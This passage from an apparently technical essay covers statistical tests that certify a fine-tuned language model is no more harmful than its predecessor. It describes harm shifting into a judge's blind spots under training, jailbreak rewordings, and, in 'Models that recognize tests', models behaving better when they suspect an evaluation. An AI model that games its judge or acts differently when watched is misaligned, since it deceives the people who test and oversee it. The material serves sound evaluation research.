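The developer can also use the records to obtain a true certificate. The developer orders the caps in advance, from cautious to aggressive, and tests each in turn, checking whether the upper confidence bound on the average of (w − 1) · c is at most m. Testing stops at the first failure, and the developer releases the policy with the last cap that passed. As with checkpoints tested in a fixed order, each test can use the full δ. This test compares the models directly, so it doesn't need p, but its δ is valid only if the weights, including ψ(x) for each prompt, are accurate.

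### Records or fresh responses

A candidate very close to the reference model can be certified with relatively few records. Suppose both models have a harm rate of 2%, the margin is 1 point, δ is 0.05 and the developer wants a 90% chance of passing. If no weight exceeds 2, the variance of (w − 1) · c is at most 0.02, and about 1,700 records are enough. A test with one fresh response from each model could need 3,400 prompts, because some of the differences between their responses are due to chance. However, 1,700 records would contain only about 34 harmful responses, so the t-test's approximation would be rough.

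Reusing recorded responses loses its advantage as the candidate diverges from the reference model. If a tenth of the recorded harmful responses have a weight of 10 and the rest have a weight of 0, certification requires about 15,400 records. Fresh sampling doesn't have this limit. The number of samples it needs depends on how the models' harm scores differ, not on how differently they phrase their answers, so two models can have a divergence of 50 nats and still be easy to compare.

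Capping also takes extra computing power for as long as the model is in use. The program has to compute both models' probabilities for every response, and it can't show the user any of a response until it has accepted all of it. At a divergence of 10 nats, a typical candidate response has a weight of around 22,000, so with a cap of 10 the program would accept about one in 2,200. Drawing candidates from the reference model instead is efficient when the cap is low, but users then get responses close to the reference model's.

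Labeling a few thousand new replies is therefore usually the better choice for chat, where a developer can generate them safely. Landesberg and Narayan also recommend new replies by default. They would rely on records alone only if at least 70% of them resemble the new model's typical output, and in their experiment only near-copies of the original model met that standard.

They make an exception for short outputs and for choices among a few tools, where records are most useful if an agent can't be tried safely. Suppose a customer-service agent either approves a refund or passes the case to a person, and accountants have already labeled the reference model's mistakes. If the reference model has a 30% chance of approving any given request and the candidate has a 45% chance, the weights are 1.5 for an approval and 0.79 for a referral. The wording of the reply doesn't matter if only the decision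 can do harm. The 5,100 records are then worth about 4,600, and the developer can estimate the cost of wrongly approved refunds without paying any new ones. If each case required ten such decisions in a row, the same number of records would be worth only about 1,850.

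## When the judge of harm is wrong

All the tests described so far rely on harm scores from a judge, which may be a person, a cost model or another language model. In HC-RLHF, Chittepu and colleagues used the same cost model for training and testing. If the judge is wrong, a test can pass a candidate that is more harmful than the reference model, and collecting more prompts can make this more likely.

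Suppose the reference model responds harmfully to 5% of prompts and the candidate to 6%. The judge never flags a harmless response, but it misses 10% of the reference model's harmful responses and 30% of the candidate's.

| | Reference model | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Harm that the judge catches | 4.5% | 4.2% |
| Harm that the judge misses | 0.5% | 1.8% |

True harm has risen by 1 percentage point, but measured harm has fallen by 0.3 points. δ limits only sampling errors, so it doesn't stop the test from passing this candidate. If the margin is half a point and the judge's labels for the two models differ on 6% of prompts, a test with 8,000 prompts and δ = 0.05 has about a 90% chance of passing it. With a margin of zero, the chance is the same if the test uses 57,000 prompts.

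Write c for the true cost of a response and ĉ for the judge's score. Then

(E_π[ĉ] − E_ref[ĉ]) − (E_π[c] − E_ref[c]) = E_π[ĉ − c] − E_ref[ĉ − c].

The comparison is therefore off by the judge's average error on the candidate's responses minus its average error on the reference model's. If the judge scores every response 0.2 too low, the errors cancel. With yes-or-no labels, equal error rates do not cancel completely. If the judge flags a share t of harmful responses and a share f of harmless ones, the same for both models, the measured difference is (t − f) times the true one, so it has the right sign but is too small. With t = 80% and f = 0, a true increase of 1.2 points is measured as 0.96 points, which is within a margin of 1 point.

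### How training makes the errors differ

Training against a cost model can produce the unequal miss rates in the table even if everything works as intended. Suppose the reward model gives every harmful response 1.29 points more than a harmless one, β is 1 and λ is 1.35. The ideal policy multiplies the probability of each response by e^(r − λĉ) and rescales. That factor is about 0.94 for harmful responses that the cost model catches and about 3.6 for those it misses, where ĉ is zero. After rescaling, caught harm falls from 4.5% to 4.2% and missed harm rises from 0.5% to 1.8%, as in the table. The constraint holds when harm is measured by the cost model. The KL divergence is only about 0.01 nats, so a KL penalty would hardly have discouraged the change.

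*The perils of optimizing learned reward functions* describes how developers first train a reward model until its average error on its training distribution is low, then train a policy to maximise the learned reward. The low error was therefore measured on responses from before the policy changed, and the same is true of a cost model's error.

Longer training against the same cost model might favour responses with missed harm even more. The judge's errors on the two models would then differ even further.

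### A theorem that tolerates errors in the cost model

Huang and colleagues proved that CAN, their method for computing λ before training, tolerates an imperfect cost model. According to their Theorem 3, the ideal policy satisfies

E_π[c] − E_ref[c] ≤ m + O(ε),

where ε is again the cost model's root-mean-square error in comparing two reference responses. They also cite a result on how ε shrinks with data: four times as many human comparisons roughly halve it. That result assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true costs. Random disagreement between raters then averages out, but a kind of harm that all raters overlook does not. The theorem also has a δ, but this is the chance that the learned models are less accurate than stated, not the chance of releasing a harmful model.

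The term O(ε) hides a factor that depends on the candidate. The proof removes any shift shared by all responses to a prompt, then bounds the cost model's average error separately for the reference model and the candidate. For the reference model, the bound is ε/√2. For the candidate, the proof reweights the reference model's responses by the importance weight w, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives a bound of √(E_ref[w²]) · ε/√2. The sum of the two bounds is the amount, given earlier, by which the true cost can exceed the permitted level.

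In the worked example, the cost model is wrong on 0.5% of the reference model's responses. If all prompts are alike, ε is about 0.1, because taking the root of a mean square makes rare errors look large. The average of w² is only 1.03, but the allowance is still 14 percentage points. The actual error in the comparison is 1.3 points, so the theorem is correct, but its bound is too loose to be useful.

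Very rare responses cause a different problem, because a labeled sample will probably miss them. Suppose the response in the earlier example, which the reference model gives once in a million tries and the candidate once in 100, is harmful and the cost model misses it. Then ε is about 0.0014 and the allowance is 1.1 points, close to the actual error of 1 point. But the developer has to know ε to calculate the allowance. If people label 10,000 of the reference model's responses, there is a 99% chance that the sample won't include this response, and the cost model will appear to make no errors.

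### A guarantee about the true reward

A more ambitious approach is to promise something about the true reward, which nobody observes. Tse, Thomas and Niekum (2025), in *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback*, introduced an algorithm for this called POSTPI, short for Policy Optimization and Safety Test for Policy Improvement. The user supplies a set of human preferences, an initial policy π_init and a failure probability δ. The guarantee is

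Pr(J(alg(D)) < J(π_init)) ≤ δ,

where J is a policy's performance under the true reward. As the name indicates, the algorithm combines policy optimization with a safety test, so it has the same broad structure as the Seldonian algorithms. The difference is that it has only preferences to work with and no recorded rewards.

If the true reward is the negative of the true harm, this guarantee is the relative constraint with a margin of zero and the initial policy as the reference model. The guarantee does not involve a judge, so it would still hold even if a learned reward made different errors on the two policies.

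Tse and colleagues tested POSTPI in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks, and found that it reliably met its guarantee. They did not show that it works on language models, where the available preferences often compare responses from the reference model or a similar one and provide little information about responses that only the candidate would give. Any guarantee of this kind must also assume something about how preferences depend on the true reward. If raters consistently prefer a confident but dangerous answer, no method can detect the danger from their preferences alone.

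Earlier work on Atari games shows how a confidence bound learned from preferences can mislead. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) inferred a range of plausible reward functions and used them to compute a 95% lower bound on a policy's performance. The bounds were good guides to true performance in Enduro and Space Invaders, but in Seaquest a policy that did nothing received a very high lower bound despite scoring no points. Such a bound accounts for differences among the plausible reward functions, but in this case they presumably all overrated this policy.

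### Bounding the judge's error rate

Another option is to prove that the judge is accurate. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) does this without holding back any labeled data for validation. PAC-Bayes theory bounds a model's error on new data using its error on the training data and a measure of its complexity. A judge that can be described in few bits can't have memorised much of its training data.

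Lamb and colleagues started from guardrail models, which are language models that classify text as safe or unsafe. They adapted these models by training very few parameters, and then compressed the adaptation. Let q̂ be the judge's error rate on n labeled responses and q its true error rate. Their bound is equivalent to saying that, with probability at least 1 − β,

q̂ · ln(q̂/q) + (1 − q̂) · ln((1 − q̂)/(1 − q)) ≤ (K · ln 2 + ln((2 + √(2n))/β)) / n,

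where K is slightly more than the length of the compressed adaptation in bits. The left-hand side is the same binary KL divergence that limited the harm rate earlier.

Describing a guardrail model's adaptation in fewer bits can substantially lower the limit on its true error rate. For one adaptation of an 8-billion-parameter model, sharing a single scaling factor across all layers cut the description from 576 bits to 80. With 10,000 labeled responses, an observed error rate of 5% and β = 0.05, that would lower the limit from 13.8% to 8.0%. Across five guardrail models, four benchmarks and two measures of error, this kind of sharing gave the tightest limit in all 40 cases.

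The bound applies to one fixed generator, which is the model the judge scores together with its sampling settings, system prompt and distribution of prompts. Fine-tuning creates a new generator, so Lamb and colleagues would require a new calculation on the candidate's responses. Calculating a separate bound for each model allows the judge's error rates to differ between them. A single bound for a mixture of both models' responses does not make the comparison reliable, because an error rate of 8% on an equal mixture could mean 16% on the candidate's responses and none on the reference model's.

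An overall error rate also combines missed harm with false alarms. In the worked example, the judge is wrong on 0.5% of the reference model's responses and 1.8% of the candidate's. Even a developer who knew both rates exactly could conclude only that the true change in harm is between −2.6 and +2.0 points. If the developer knew only that the judge's error rate was at most 8% on each model, the range would extend 16 points in either direction. These bounds are useful for choosing a judge but far too wide to certify a margin of 1 point.

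### Correcting for missed harm and false alarms

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, estimate the two kinds of error separately. People label a small random sample of a model's responses. The judge labels the same sample and a much larger one. The small sample gives estimates of t, the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and f, the share of harmless responses that it flags. If the true harm rate is R, the judge flags a share

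R_J = t · R + f · (1 − R)

of all responses. A limit of α on true harm therefore becomes a limit of α′ = f + (t − f) · α on flagged responses. Because t and f are only estimates, the test lowers this limit further, and passes the model if the flagged share in the large sample is below

α′ − z · √( α′(1 − α′)/n_J + α² · t(1 − t)/n₁ + (1 − α)² · f(1 − f)/n₀ ).

n_J is the number of responses in the large sample, while n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless responses in the human-labeled one. For a 5% error rate, z is 1.645. The first term under the root covers noise in the large sample, and the others cover the uncertainty in t and f.

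Suppose the limit is 5%, t is 90% and f is 2%. People have labeled 1,000 responses, 30 of them harmful, and the judge has labeled 10,000 more. Then α′ is 6.4%, and the corrected limit is about 5.5%. A model with a true harm rate of 3% has about a 94% chance of passing. A test that used only the 1,000 human labels would pass it about 95% of the time, so adding the judge's labels doesn't improve the test in this case.

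This happens because harm is rare, so even a small f produces many false alarms. In this example they make up about 42% of all flags. Feng and colleagues derive the exact condition under which the judge helps, which demands a more accurate judge as harm becomes rarer. Here it would require f to be below about 1.7%.

The experiments covered two small models that classify online comments as toxic, as well as Alpaca-7B's responses to prompts from the SafeRLHF data. Llama models served as judges. Tests set to a 5% error rate wrongly passed harmful models about as rarely as intended. With a reliable judge, the corrected test recognised acceptable models considerably more often than a test using only human labels, but with a poor judge it could do worse. A simulation used a limit of 25% and only 100 human labels, which is far from the conditions for testing a safety-trained chat model.

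The method assumes that the human labels are correct, that both samples come from the same distribution and that the judge flags harmful responses more often than harmless ones. The developer also has to choose the judge using separate data. The paper's abstract says the method controls the error rate in finite samples, but the theorem includes error terms that vanish only as the samples grow. One of these terms depends on how many harmful responses people have labeled, so with 30 it may be substantial. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation may be poor for rare failures and suggest exact binomial intervals instead.

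*Noisy but Valid* compares one model with a fixed limit. To compare two models, a developer would have to estimate t and f for each. In the worked example, this gives the correct rates, 4.5% / 0.9 = 5% for the reference model and 4.2% / 0.7 = 6% for the candidate. If the developer pools the human labels, the estimate of t is about 79% for both models. The corrected rates are then 5.7% and 5.3%, and the candidate still looks safer.

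### Correcting the difference directly

Prediction-powered inference, a technique from 2023, does not need t and f at all. It starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to reduce their sampling noise. Applied to paired differences, the estimate is

h̄ + λ · (j̄_large − j̄_small),

where h̄ is the average difference according to people on a small random sample of prompts, j̄_small is the judge's average on the same prompts, and j̄_large is its average on a much larger sample. λ is a weight on the judge, unrelated to the Lagrange multiplier. The original method sets it to 1. A later version, PPI++, chooses the value that minimises the variance.

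Suppose people label both models' responses to 5,000 prompts, and the judge labels responses to another 100,000. By chance, the small sample contains unusually many prompts on which the candidate does harm. People find an increase of 1.4 points there, while the judge finds an increase of 0.1. On the large sample, the judge finds a decrease of 0.3. With λ = 1, the estimate is

1.4 + (−0.3 − 0.1) = 1.0 point,

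which is the true increase. The judge is biased in favour of the candidate, but by the same amount on average in both samples, so the bias cancels. What remains is information about how unusual the small sample was. This works even if the judge's error rates differ between the models, provided that people label responses from both and that the small sample is a random draw from the same prompts.

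If the two models never respond harmfully to the same prompt, the standard error is 0.47 points with the human labels alone and 0.23 points when the judge's labels are added. Using the judge's labels alone would give a standard error of only 0.09 points, but the estimate would be a decrease of 0.3 points, the only one of the three with the wrong sign.

The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the paired differences found by people and by the judge. With the best λ and a very large judge-labeled sample, the number of human-labeled prompts needed is multiplied by 1 − ρ². The earlier test with a margin of 1 point, which needed 5,100 prompts, would need about 1,840 if ρ is 0.8 and 3,800 if ρ is 0.5. A judge whose differences are unrelated to people's saves nothing, but PPI++ would give it a weight near zero, so it would do little damage.

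Feng and colleagues found in their experiments that prediction-powered tests usually identified acceptable models more often than the test based on t and f. They still see an advantage in estimating t and f, which show how a judge fails and help in choosing a better one. A developer can use the same human labels to calculate the prediction-powered estimate, for deciding whether the model is acceptable, and t and f, for diagnosing the judge's errors.

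### An independent judge and labels on both models

A practical test can combine a judge that was not used in training with human labels on responses from both the original and fine-tuned models. The judge should not be used to choose checkpoints either, because selecting for the lowest measured harm also favours checkpoints whose harm the judge misses.

An independent judge helps only to the extent that its blind spots differ from those of the training cost model. Suppose the new judge also misses 10% of the reference model's harmful responses. If its misses are unrelated to the cost model's, the measured rate in the worked example rises from 4.5% to 5.4%, which is close to the true increase. But if it misses half of the harmful responses that the cost model misses, the measured rate rises to only about 4.9%, which a margin of half a point would allow. Two judges trained on the same set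 of human comparisons probably share some blind spots, so it is better to build the new judge from a different base model and train it on different data.

The human labels are still necessary because nobody knows in advance how much the blind spots overlap. The developer draws prompts at random from the test set and has people label both models' responses, without telling them which model wrote each response or how the judge scored it. Checking only the responses that the judge flagged would reveal its false alarms but not the harm it missed. The developer then computes a prediction-powered estimate of the difference and releases the candidate only if the upper confidence bound is within the margin. At ρ = 0.8, a margin of 1 point takes about 3,700 human labels, two for each prompt.

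These labels may show that the judge misses far more of the candidate's harmful responses than of the reference model's. If so, the developer has good reason to retrain the cost model, and the labeled responses are ideal training data. After training on them, though, the developer needs to test the next candidate on new prompts.

All of this assumes that human labels are correct, but the BeaverTails workers agreed on only about 82% of safety labels. If raters make the same errors equally often for both models, the measured difference shrinks, as it does with an automated judge. If fine-tuning makes harmful replies more polite or more technical, raters may miss more of the candidate's harm than of the reference model's, which would again bias the estimate. Feng and colleagues warn that any bias in the human labels carries over to the certificate. Experts could measure the bias by relabelling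 a random part of the sample, but only for the kinds of harm they can recognise.

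## What a passed test leaves uncovered

A passed test covers only one saved model, prompts like those in the test, and the harms the judge scored. Several recent experiments show how fine-tuning can raise harm and how much of the increase such a test can miss.

### How often fine-tuning raises harm

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tuned two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two collections of ordinary questions and answers. They repeated each run with five random seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. With some extra runs on Llama's own answers, this gave 150 checkpoints. Each one received the 440 harmful requests of SORRY-Bench, and a language model judged whether it complied. Compliance rose substantially for both models on both collections. (The paper calls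 the starting models instruction-tuned but links to the raw versions, so they may have had little safety training to lose.)

Changing only the random seed made a large difference. In the most extreme case, one Llama run complied with 73% of the requests and another with 82% after the same number of passes through the same data. Part of this gap comes from chance in sampling the responses, but a developer who retrains a certified model with the same recipe still needs to test the new version.

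Harm rose much less when Llama trained on its own answers to the same questions, which suggests that the new content caused most of the increase. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's interface, and it became safer on average. They suspect that OpenAI adds its own safeguards.

In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) found more mixed results with parameter-efficient methods, which freeze the original weights and train a small number of new ones. They tuned four chat models on harmless conversations and tested 235 of the resulting models on 330 harmful requests. The rate of unsafe responses rose by an average of 2.58 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Methods that make small adjustments inside the network often preserved or improved safety, while methods that place trained vectors in front of the user's prompt more often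 reduced it. Llama's safety barely changed, but Gemma's got clearly worse. Another 96 models, tuned on programming tasks, became significantly less safe overall.

Latif and colleagues compared two OLMo 3 models trained from the same base model, one for chat and one for reasoning. The reasoning model gave unsafe answers more often, by 3.7 points on SORRY-Bench (95% interval 1.2 to 6.2) and by 5.6 points on AILuminate, a set of 1,200 prompts (3.7 to 7.5). The two models also differed in their training data, so reasoning may not be the cause.

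The same audit tested VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model, and Qwen2.5-3B, the model it was trained from. On 1,200 AILuminate prompts, Qwen2.5-3B gave 186 unsafe answers, or 15.5%. VibeThinker gave 140, but it reached a final answer on only 765 of the prompts. The result of a no-worse test would therefore have depended on whether the scoring counted prompts without a final answer.

If the developer excludes unanswered prompts, VibeThinker's rate is 18.3%, an increase of 2.8 points, and the model fails. If the developer counts them as safe, the rate is 11.7%, and the model passes at δ = 0.05 even with a margin of zero. Latif and colleagues point out that a missing answer is not a refusal. They also found harmful content in the reasoning of 20.8% of VibeThinker's responses, and users of an open-weight model can read that reasoning. The developer therefore has to decide before the test which parts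 of a response count and how to score an unfinished one.

### Prompts and settings that change after release

A certificate is valid only if users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. If the distribution shifts only moderately, a bound on the harm rate still gives some protection. If no prompt becomes more than w times as common after release as in the test, the harm rate can grow at most w-fold. Usama and Qadir apply this argument to the rate at which an update changes a model's decisions.

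The argument fails for the difference between two models, because improvements on some prompts offset harm on others. Suppose the candidate alone responds harmfully to 3% of the test prompts, and the reference model alone responds harmfully to another 4%. The candidate's rate of harmful responses is then 1 percentage point lower. If the first group of prompts doubles in frequency and the second disappears, the candidate's rate becomes 6 points higher than the reference model's.

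A developer can guard against this by limiting the increases alone. Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026), in *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, do so for models that engineers have compressed by storing numbers with fewer bits. They bound the average of any increase in loss over the reference model and count every improvement as zero. For harm, the corresponding quantity is

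E[max(c(x, y) − c(x, y_ref), 0)].

In the example, the fine-tuned model responds harmfully and the original does not on 3% of prompts. Doubling the frequency of any prompts can raise this share to at most 6%. However, the share also includes differences due to chance. If a model has a 10% chance of responding harmfully to each prompt, comparing it with an identical copy gives a share of 9%. Averaging several responses to each prompt reduces this error.

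Attackers shift the distribution of requests without limit, since they search for the ones that work best. Latif and colleagues reworded the SORRY-Bench requests in 20 ways, including slang, persuasion, ciphers and translation. The table shows how often four models complied, as scored by the benchmark's own judge.

| Model | Original requests | Average over 20 rewordings | Most effective rewording |
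|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.2% | 38.0% | 94.3% |
| VibeThinker-3B | 38.5% | 29.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.1% | 32.8% | 91.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.2% | 21.0% | 58.5% |

VibeThinker complied more often than its starting model with the original requests but less often with the reworded ones. Some of its low compliance rates may reflect a failure to decode a cipher or finish an answer. But the persuasive requests needed no decoding, and Qwen2.5-3B complied with 88% of them on average, a higher rate than VibeThinker's under any rewording.

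Qwen2.5-1.5B looked safer than Claude Opus 4.8 on the original requests, but its compliance reached 91.5% when the requests were reworded to misrepresent their purpose. A developer can add such rewordings to the test. The certificate then covers those rewordings, but attackers can still invent new ones after release.

Users may also change the model's settings, such as temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common when raised. A certificate obtained at one temperature does not cover a higher one. One version of OLMo 3 gave unsafe answers to 6.0% of AILuminate prompts at a temperature of 1.0 and to 14.1% at 1.3.

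### Increases hidden by an average

Taraghi and colleagues found no significant change in overall safety, but safety changed significantly in five of their eleven categories of harm. Responses about malware became safer, while those about fraud, privacy, adult content and child abuse became less safe. Adult content and child abuse were among the safest categories before tuning and among those that deteriorated most. A developer who cares far more about child abuse than about malware would miss this by looking only at the overall average.

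The same models also treated some social groups less fairly, which a test made up of dangerous requests would not detect. In one example, Taraghi and colleagues gave the models a short text about a boy and a girl, then asked who is bad at math. The text did not contain the answer, so the correct response was that nobody could tell. Tuned models gave this kind of response less often than the originals. Across all the questions, accuracy fell most on those about sexual orientation and nationality.

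Usama and Qadir give a more extreme example of a hidden change. They trained models to give new, false answers about 400 facts, with a penalty meant to preserve all other answers. Outside those facts, one model changed only 5.3% of its decisions overall, but about nine in ten of its answers to similar questions about other people and things.

The remedy is to test each important group separately. A group that sends 1% of all prompts would supply only about 51 of 5,100 random test prompts, so the developer has to collect more from that group. Separate tests still don't cover a group that nobody thought to name. A limit on the worst prompt-by-prompt differences doesn't require named groups, but it needs many responses to each prompt.

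### Harms too rare for the sample

A test may find no cases of a serious harm simply because it is rare. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that the test can't rule out with error rate δ is the one for which this chance equals δ:

p = 1 − δ^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/δ) / n.

Finding zero cases in n trials shows only, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3/n, since ln(1/0.05) is about 3. Eamaz and Soltanalian use the same formula when independent samples show no disagreement between two versions of a model.

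Taraghi and colleagues used 30 prompts in each category. Three of their four starting models gave no unsafe responses about child abuse, but the true rate on such prompts could still be as high as 9.5%. If a model gave no harmful responses to 5,100 prompts, the rate could still be as high as about 0.06%. For an agent that handles two million conversations a week, that would be nearly 1,200 harmful ones. To show that a harm occurs less than once in 100,000 conversations, a developer needs about 300,000 conversations without a single case.

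Comparing two rare rates also takes many prompts. Suppose both models cause a certain harm on one in 10,000 prompts, never on the same prompt, and the developer will tolerate a doubling of that rate. A test with δ = 0.05 and a 90% chance of passing an equally harmful candidate needs about 170,000 prompts.

Testing on dangerous prompts directly takes far fewer prompts than sampling from all of them. If one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous and the candidate gives no harmful responses when tested on 3,000 dangerous prompts, its rate of harmful responses to such prompts is below 0.1%, and they add less than one in ten million to its overall rate. This calculation requires a representative sample of dangerous prompts and a good estimate of how common they are. It does not cover harmful responses to prompts that looked innocent.

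### Harms that nobody scored

Training a model on one narrow task can change its behavior on many others. Fraser and colleagues describe an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained a language model to write insecure code. The model then behaved badly on a range of unrelated questions, which a developer who tested only its code would have missed.

Usama and Qadir trained models to file news about science and technology under business. In the training data, business was always option C and science and technology was always option D. The models learned the intended rule, but they also began choosing C over D more often in unrelated multiple-choice questions. About 90% of the decisions that changed were unrelated to classifying news, and accuracy on other subjects fell by about 11 points. Shuffling the options during training eliminated the loss of accuracy, but many unrelated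 decisions still changed.

A test of refusals can miss such changes. Models tuned on medical questions changed their decision to refuse on at most 2.1% of 720 unsafe prompts, and rerunning the original models changed the decision on up to 1.0%. But the tuned models changed 10% to 16% of their answers to questions outside medicine. Most of these changes made a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right, in nearly equal numbers, so average accuracy rose by about one point. People who relied on the tuned models' answers to legal questions could have been badly misled.

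Counting refusals can also miss changes in how harmful the responses are. GPT-4o-mini complied with fewer harmful requests after tuning, but when it did comply with requests for hate speech, some of its responses were more toxic than before.

### Limiting every change in behavior

A developer can guard against harms that nobody has thought of by limiting how often the new model behaves differently from the original in any way. Usama and Qadir ask the developer to declare, before training, which prompts an update should affect, and to publish a digital fingerprint of the declaration so that nobody can alter it later. After training, the original and new models answer the same prompts, and every changed decision outside the declaration counts as leakage.

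If leakage is at most 5%, any harm that depends on these decisions can have risen by at most 5 percentage points outside the declared subject. This holds even for harms that nobody has scored, and the test needs no human labels. But a 5-point limit is loose compared with a margin of 1 point, and the test also counts improvements as leakage.

Ordinary fine-tuning leaked too much to pass at 5%. A stronger KL penalty on the training prompts did not reliably help. In one set of runs, it reduced leakage but removed nearly half of the intended change in how the models filed news. In another, it kept that change, but one model still leaked 24%. Anchoring worked better. It adds a KL penalty on other prompts, in the same format as those the model will see in use. This keeps the new model's decisions on those prompts close to the original model's.

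The test also has a lower limit, which Usama and Qadir call the self-disagreement floor. They measured it by running an unchanged model twice, with the prompts batched differently each time. Batching slightly changes how the computer rounds numbers. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model picks, and all later tokens depend on that choice. Long responses therefore diverge much more often than short ones.

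The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B's answers changed outside medicine. For chat, it counts only changes that another language model classified as substantive.

| Type of output | Same model, different batches | Ordinary medical tuning | Medical tuning with anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of answer letter | 0.7% | 9.9% | 1.4% |
| Written answer to a multiple-choice question | 0.2% | 10.4% | 1.8% |
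| Open-ended chat | 21.4% | 42.2% | 24.3% |

No certificate can limit leakage to 5% when the unchanged model differs from itself 21% of the time. Anchoring brought chat responses close to that level, but this shows only that the update added little to the existing variation. The limit on unscored harms therefore applies to short decisions, such as choosing a category, but not to open conversation. Software that gives the same results regardless of how inputs are batched might remove much of the problem.

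Rerunning a model can also change its result on a harm test, though less severely. Latif and colleagues ran the same version of OLMo 3 twice with the same settings and measured unsafe rates of 3.0% and 3.9% on SORRY-Bench. That 0.9-point difference is almost as large as a 1-point margin.

### Models that recognize tests

Anyone who relies on a harm test also assumes that the model behaves the same way for testers as for users. If a model can recognize a test and behaves better during it, the test measures behavior that users will not see.

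The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such a test provides very little evidence about how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test, although the result does not show that suspicion made the model behave better.

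A hypothetical candidate model responds harmfully to 1% of the prompts it treats as tests and 10% of all others. If it treats 96% of test prompts as tests, its measured harm rate is 0.96 · 1% + 0.04 · 10%, or about 1.4%. A reference model with a constant rate of 2% would look more harmful. But if the candidate never treats real users' prompts as tests, its harm rate in use is 10%, five times the reference model's. Using more test prompts would increase confidence in the wrong ranking.

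The developer could examine the remaining 4% separately. In a test with 5,100 prompts, that is about 200 responses. If none of them were harmful, that would put an upper limit of about 1.5% on the rate of harmful responses. However, these prompts are not a random sample, and a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

Using real prompts is a better approach. Usama and Qadir propose running the candidate alongside the current model on live traffic, without showing users the candidate's answers, so that the prompts contain no signs of a test. This works less well for agents, because simulated tools or blocked actions can reveal that the situation is not real.

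### Successive releases

A certificate covers one release, but developers update their models repeatedly. Testing ten releases at δ = 0.05 can carry the same risk as testing ten candidates for a single release. If every candidate is just over the limit, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Dividing δ among the releases, as among checkpoints, keeps that chance below 5%.

Even when every test result is correct, harmfulness can rise by up to one margin per release if each release becomes the reference for the next. Comparing every release with the original model instead would keep the total rise within one margin.

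Usama and Qadir measured both approaches on a sequence of four anchored updates, although their limits applied to changed decisions rather than harm. The certified limits for the four updates added up to 12.0% for Qwen and 17.6% for Llama. Comparing the last model directly with the original gave limits of 5.2% and 6.8%. The direct limits are lower partly because some updates change the same decisions or reverse earlier changes.

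The choice of reference model can affect the result, as it does for OLMo 3. Its chat version went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. On SORRY-Bench, Latif and colleagues measured unsafe rates of 3.0%, 5.3% and 3.9% after these stages. The final model looks 1.4 points safer than the DPO model but 0.9 points more harmful than the supervised fine-tuned model. The latter difference could be noise, since a second run of the supervised fine-tuned model also gave 3.9%. On AILuminate, the unsafe rate rose at both steps, from 4.8% to 8.9% to 9.8%.

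A fixed reference also has drawbacks. A later model can lose improvements made in the releases in between unless the developer also tests against those releases, as Feng and colleagues proposed. The developer also has to keep the old model running for comparisons, and the test needs more prompts as newer models disagree with the original more often. If the newest model disagrees with the original on 12% of prompts instead of 6%, the test needs about 10,300 prompts instead of 5,100.

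Reusing the same test prompts for every release creates another problem, because past results influence which model the developer trains next. Usama and Qadir allow for this by dividing δ among all the possible sequences of earlier decisions. If the developer accepts or rejects one candidate per update, ten updates have 1,024 possible sequences. The running example then requires roughly 24,000 prompts, but the developer can use the same ones for all ten releases, provided nobody trains on them or reads the failed responses.

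The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also relies on comparisons between models. The European Commission notes that the code's safety chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies that sign the code should publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports when needed to reduce risks, except for models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer". A rule like this prevents gradual drift only if the comparison model has had a full assessment of its own.
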